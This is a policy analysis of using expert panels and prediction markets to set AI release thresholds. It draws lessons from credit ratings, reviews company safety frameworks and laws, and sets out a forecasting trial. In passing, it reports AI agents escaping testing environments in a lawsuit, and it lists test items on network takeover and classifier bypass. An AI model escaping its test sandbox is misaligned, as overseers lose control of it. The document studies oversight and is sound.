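The evidence on accuracy is the part of the financial record that applies least to AI. Cantor and Mann could score two kinds of rating against 299 defaults in seven years, and a missed payment is easy to recognise and to trace to a borrower. Serious harms from AI are much rarer and harder to trace to one model. Credit prices also come from investors who already stand to lose large sums if a borrower fails, whereas most of the people an AI model might harm have nothing to trade. Even in credit, more companies have ratings than actively traded CDSs, so a rule that depended on prices would leave out many borrowers. A similar rule for AI would probably leave out nearly all models except the most famous.

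The failure of the mortgage ratings is more relevant, because it didn't depend on how often bonds default. Raters with a good record on corporate bonds graded a new product with little history and underestimated how many loans would fail together. A panel with a good record of forecasting benchmark scores could make the same mistake about a new kind of AI agent, especially if thousands of businesses run the same agent.

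The capital rules also gave issuers good reason to argue over a single notch. For every $100 million of mortgage securities it held, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital if they were rated AA and $4 million if they were rated A. A release rule with a single threshold at 2% would likewise give a developer a strong reason to push for a rating of 1.9% instead of 2.1%. If the required safeguards increased gradually with the rating, a small error or a slightly lenient rating would matter less.

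In the CoCo example, the price was stable when conversion was an even exchange that left the value of the traders' holdings unchanged at the trigger. A contract on harm from an AI model can't easily meet that condition, because the safeguards that a high price triggers are supposed to make the harm less likely. A contract on a test that will be run with or without the safeguards comes much closer.

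Test results are also the closest equivalent AI has to a bank's capital ratio. They have a similar weakness, because a model can pass every planned test and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested for. A supervisor with discretion can act in such a case, as the US government did when it restricted Fable 5, but outsiders still can't tell whether that was a false alarm.

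## Could a panel or a market inform a deployment threshold today?

AI companies currently decide whether to release their own models, with advice from staff and sometimes from outsiders. Their procedures resemble a bank supervisor's case-by-case judgment much more than an automatic trigger.

### Who decides now

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the staff's Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. They need both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks.

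Outside reviewers of a Risk Report have 30 days to comment publicly, possibly after the chief executive has approved the report. They can disagree openly, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers models that could automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. It gained both powers in April, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The change log describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but the policy doesn't require them to give a probability.

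OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the leaders' decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

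In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising this framework because its Astra model was close to "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI put two models with that rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on sale in November, so a top rating doesn't rule out a release.

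OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company has also begun to let outsiders work on its premises, in a pilot with METR and three other research organisations described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

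The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern. If a model reaches a capability threshold, staff write a safety case, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is adequate. METR notes that two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, rely more on quantitative benchmarks than most companies.

The law gives developers duties but leaves the release decision to them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither act requires an official to approve a release, though a state can sue afterwards. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which AI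 agents escaped testing environments.

The European Union comes closer to giving experts a formal role. Companies that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, must define in advance which risks they will accept. They can express their risk estimates in words or numbers. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and may use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. The Act itself provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission, not the panel, then decides whether to investigate and whether to order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

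OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, comes close to setting a risk threshold. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm and doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. But it defines those levels by what a model can do, plus a safety margin. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion set a minimum severity of harm. None of these policies or laws sets a maximum probability of harm for a release or gives market prices a role.

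Governments also intervene informally. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

### What would prove a rating right?

The usefulness of a numerical threshold depends on the accuracy of the ratings compared with it. Suppose a panel gives each of many deployments a 1% chance of causing a defined harm within a year, but the true chance is 3%. Over 300 *model-years* (300 deployments observed for a year each), the panel's forecasts imply 3 harms on average, while the true risk implies 9. An auditor could declare the panel too optimistic if at least 7 harms occur. This rule would catch the panel's error about 80% of the time. If the 1% forecasts were correct, the rule would wrongly fault the panel about 3% of the time.

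For rarer harms, the auditor needs just as many harms and therefore many more deployments:

| Stated risk | True risk | Model-years needed | Time at 50 deployments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25 | 6 months |
| 1% | 3% | 300 | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 60 years |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 30,000 | 600 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that harms are independent. One flaw or one criminal group could affect many deployments in the same year. If the correlation between any two of the year's 50 deployments is only 0.02, they provide about as much information as

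50 / (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 25

independent deployments, so the six years become twelve.

Even if no harm occurred, the auditor would need 149 model-years to show with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 2% a year, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Models and safeguards will change completely in that time, so a panel's record on old deployments may be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

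Lesser incidents are much more frequent, so they can partly test a panel. Suppose a panel predicts that AI agents will take 200 unauthorised actions next year, and they take 210. The panel is evidently good at forecasting such incidents, but to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar harm, it also needs to know how often an incident leads to one. The yearly chance is about 2% if this happens once in 10,000 incidents, and 19% if it happens once in 1,000. The panel's good record doesn't help it choose between these figures. Lesser incidents may also have different causes from billion-dollar harms, since the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests were not working for criminals.

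Testing a panel on frequent incidents is more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. A panel that can't forecast these incidents probably can't forecast catastrophes either, but forecasting incidents well doesn't show that it can forecast catastrophes.

### Where to put the line

Since nobody can verify ratings of rare harms soon, a deployment threshold has to allow for errors in those ratings. It should also reflect how much harm a needless delay or a missed danger would do.

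Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or spend 60 days improving its safeguards. The delay would cost $80 million, including the benefits that users would miss. The harm would cost $5 billion, and the new safeguards would remove four-fifths of the risk that the release adds. If that added risk is *p*,

expected cost of releasing now = *p* × $5 billion

expected cost of waiting = $80 million + *p* × $1 billion

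The two are equal when *p* is 2%, so that is the threshold.

| Added risk | Releasing now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $85 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $90 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3% | $150 million | $110 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $180 million |

A needless delay can waste at most $80 million, while releasing at a risk of 10% costs $320 million more than waiting. If the harm were $50 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. The threshold also depends on who pays for the harm. By the same calculation, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the $5 billion would wait only if the risk was above 20%, which is a strong reason for someone else to set the threshold. If the harm could be thousands of deaths, a comparison in dollars is a poor guide, and a regulator may reasonably choose a much lower threshold.

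The 2% limit applies to the true risk, but the company sees only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the true risk is within a factor of three of it about two-thirds of the time. An error that triples the risk matters more than one that divides it by three, so the average true risk is higher than the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of ratios, and *f* is the typical factor,

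average true risk ≈ estimate × e^((ln *f*)² / 2)

With a factor of three, the average true risk is about 1.8 times the estimate, so the company should wait whenever the estimate exceeds 1.1%. With a factor of five, the limit on the estimate falls to about 0.55%.

OpenAI already applies a safety margin without quantifying it. According to its governance framework, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That is sensible when the extra safeguards add little burden. But if tests can no longer rule out the threshold for any new model, every new model gets the same treatment and the rating stops being useful.

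The company also needs a rule for what to do when panel members disagree. Take the earlier panel of five, whose estimates of the added risk were 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and suppose each member is equally likely to be right. Releasing the model now would cost $144 million on average and waiting would cost $109 million, so the company should wait. If it could first find out who was right, it would release the model in the three safer cases and wait in the other two, at an average cost of $72 million. A test that settled the disagreement would therefore be worth about $37 million, many times the cost of the laboratory trial of beginners. A real test would settle only part of the disagreement, but it could still be worth much more than it cost.

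A company could delay a model's release if the panel's mean risk estimate exceeds the limit, and order a further test if any member's estimate exceeds it and that member gives a reason others can check. One worried expert could then force the company to investigate, but would have less power to block the release alone.

### Four uses for a forecast

A company can start by using forecasts where a mistake would do little harm, even if it doesn't trust them enough to base a release decision on them.

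| Use | Accuracy | Speed | Main cost | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that triggers more tests | Modest accuracy is enough | Days, if the raters are ready | Unnecessary tests | Possible with a closed group | Good, since the test gives reasons |
| Closed market on tests or verdicts | Probably useful, but untested on AI | Hours | Staff time and small prizes | Good | Weak, since prices lack reasons |
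| Panel that can delay a release | Unproven for rare harms | Weeks | Needless delays | Good, with confidentiality agreements | Good, if the panel publishes reasons |
| Binding price trigger | Unproven, and the rule distorts the price | Immediate, even for false alarms | Very large subsidy | Poor for a public market | Very weak |

*Triggering more tests* requires the least trust in the rater. A rater about as accurate as the replication markets would wrongly flag roughly a quarter of harmless models, but testing those models for another week might be acceptable. The EU's scientific panel already has a similar role, since its alerts can lead to an investigation. A low forecast should never cancel a planned test, so that a developer would gain little by pushing the forecast down.

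*A closed market* requires more trust if engineers plan safeguards around its prices before the test results are in. The replication studies suggest that such a market could usefully predict the results of defined tests, and the earlier example of twenty contracts needed less than $14,000 in prizes. The organiser could also use a market on a panel's future verdict to judge when new evidence justifies reconvening the panel.

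*A panel with power to delay* would have more authority than any of the company policies described here gives outside experts. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, those flagged by a moderately accurate rater had a 1.3% chance of serious harm. In the cost example, that would not justify a 60-day delay, which is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 2%. A 30-day delay would cost $40 million and be worthwhile above 1%, provided that the developer could add the same safeguards in half the time. So even a fallible panel could be worth having if its delays were short and it had to present new evidence to extend them.

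The panel would also need to be in place before the model is finished. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months, and a typical Delphi study takes at least as long. A standing panel that followed the model through training could respond much faster. The developer shouldn't appoint the panel. OpenAI's leaders appoint the company's Safety Advisory Group, but Anthropic's requirement that its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers is a better starting point.

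*A binding price trigger* requires the most trust and has the weakest evidence behind it. A developer could push down the price in a thin market for very little money, and even without manipulation, the price would partly reflect what traders expected the rule to do.

Companies may not keep such a promise anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the change acknowledged that the old policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and welcomed the end of some requirements that seemed to distort the company's safety work. A company that won't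 commit to pausing based on its own test results is unlikely to do so based on a market price that a competitor can move.

### A trial that could run now

Nobody has compared a panel and a market on the same AI evaluations before release, but companies could start with their next models. Such a trial would cover 40 deployments, with ten yes/no questions about each. One question might be whether the model will take over a simulated network in at least 8 of 10 attempts, and another whether testers will bypass its classifiers within 20 hours. Two of the ten should concern outcomes that seem only about 10% likely, because risk thresholds are set at low probabilities.

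The organiser would recruit 40 people, including evaluators, outside specialists and forecasters with good records, and divide them at random. Twenty would form a panel using a shortened IDEA protocol, and the other twenty would trade in a closed market with an automated market maker. Both groups would get the same confidential documents and a week to work. After 20 deployments they would swap methods, so that a stronger group could not make one method look better. A formula that uses only earlier models' benchmark results would provide a third forecast, to show whether people forecast better than the formula.

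Testers could not take part in the forecasting, and the organiser would seal the forecasts until the tests were finished. The developer would have to agree to complete the tests even if it withheld the model.

The main measure would be the difference in Brier score between the panel's mean estimate and the market's average price over the last day before testing. The organiser would fix both rules in advance. Suppose the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is plausible if the two forecasts usually differ by about 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs

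(2.8 × 0.10 / 0.02)² = 196 independent questions

Questions about the same model are not independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 questions, at ten per model, are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. That is just enough to detect a difference of 0.02, which is about what the IARPA tournament gained by using elite forecasters. The tournament's gap between ordinary team polls and markets was only 0.006 on the same scale, which would take more than 2,000 independent questions to detect. The trial could therefore detect only a large difference between the methods.

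The 80 questions about unlikely results would test calibration separately. If a method gave each result a 10% chance, the organiser should expect 8 of them to occur. If 13 or more counted as a failure, a well-calibrated method would fail about 5% of the time, and a method that gave 10% to results with a true chance of 20% would fail about 84% of the time. Correlated results would make this check somewhat weaker.

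If each participant spent four hours on each deployment at $150 an hour, their time would cost $960,000. The market maker could open each market at the formula's forecast. If the formula was well calibrated and *b* was $1,000, the sponsor's expected loss over the 400 markets would be at most $277,000. The total of about $1.2 million is less than the cost of the laboratory trial. If half of the year's 50 notable deployments took part, the trial would last about a year and a half. For roughly another $750,000, a further group of 20 could trade on public information alone, which would show how much the confidential documents improve a forecast.

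The outside assessors now working at OpenAI would be natural hosts, since their pilot already has procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The organiser should also announce beforehand what each result would lead to. If neither method beat the formula by 0.02, companies could use the formula to choose extra tests and save the experts' time. If either did, companies could use the better one instead. A panel that also passed the calibration check could then get temporary power to delay a release for 30 days, with published reasons.
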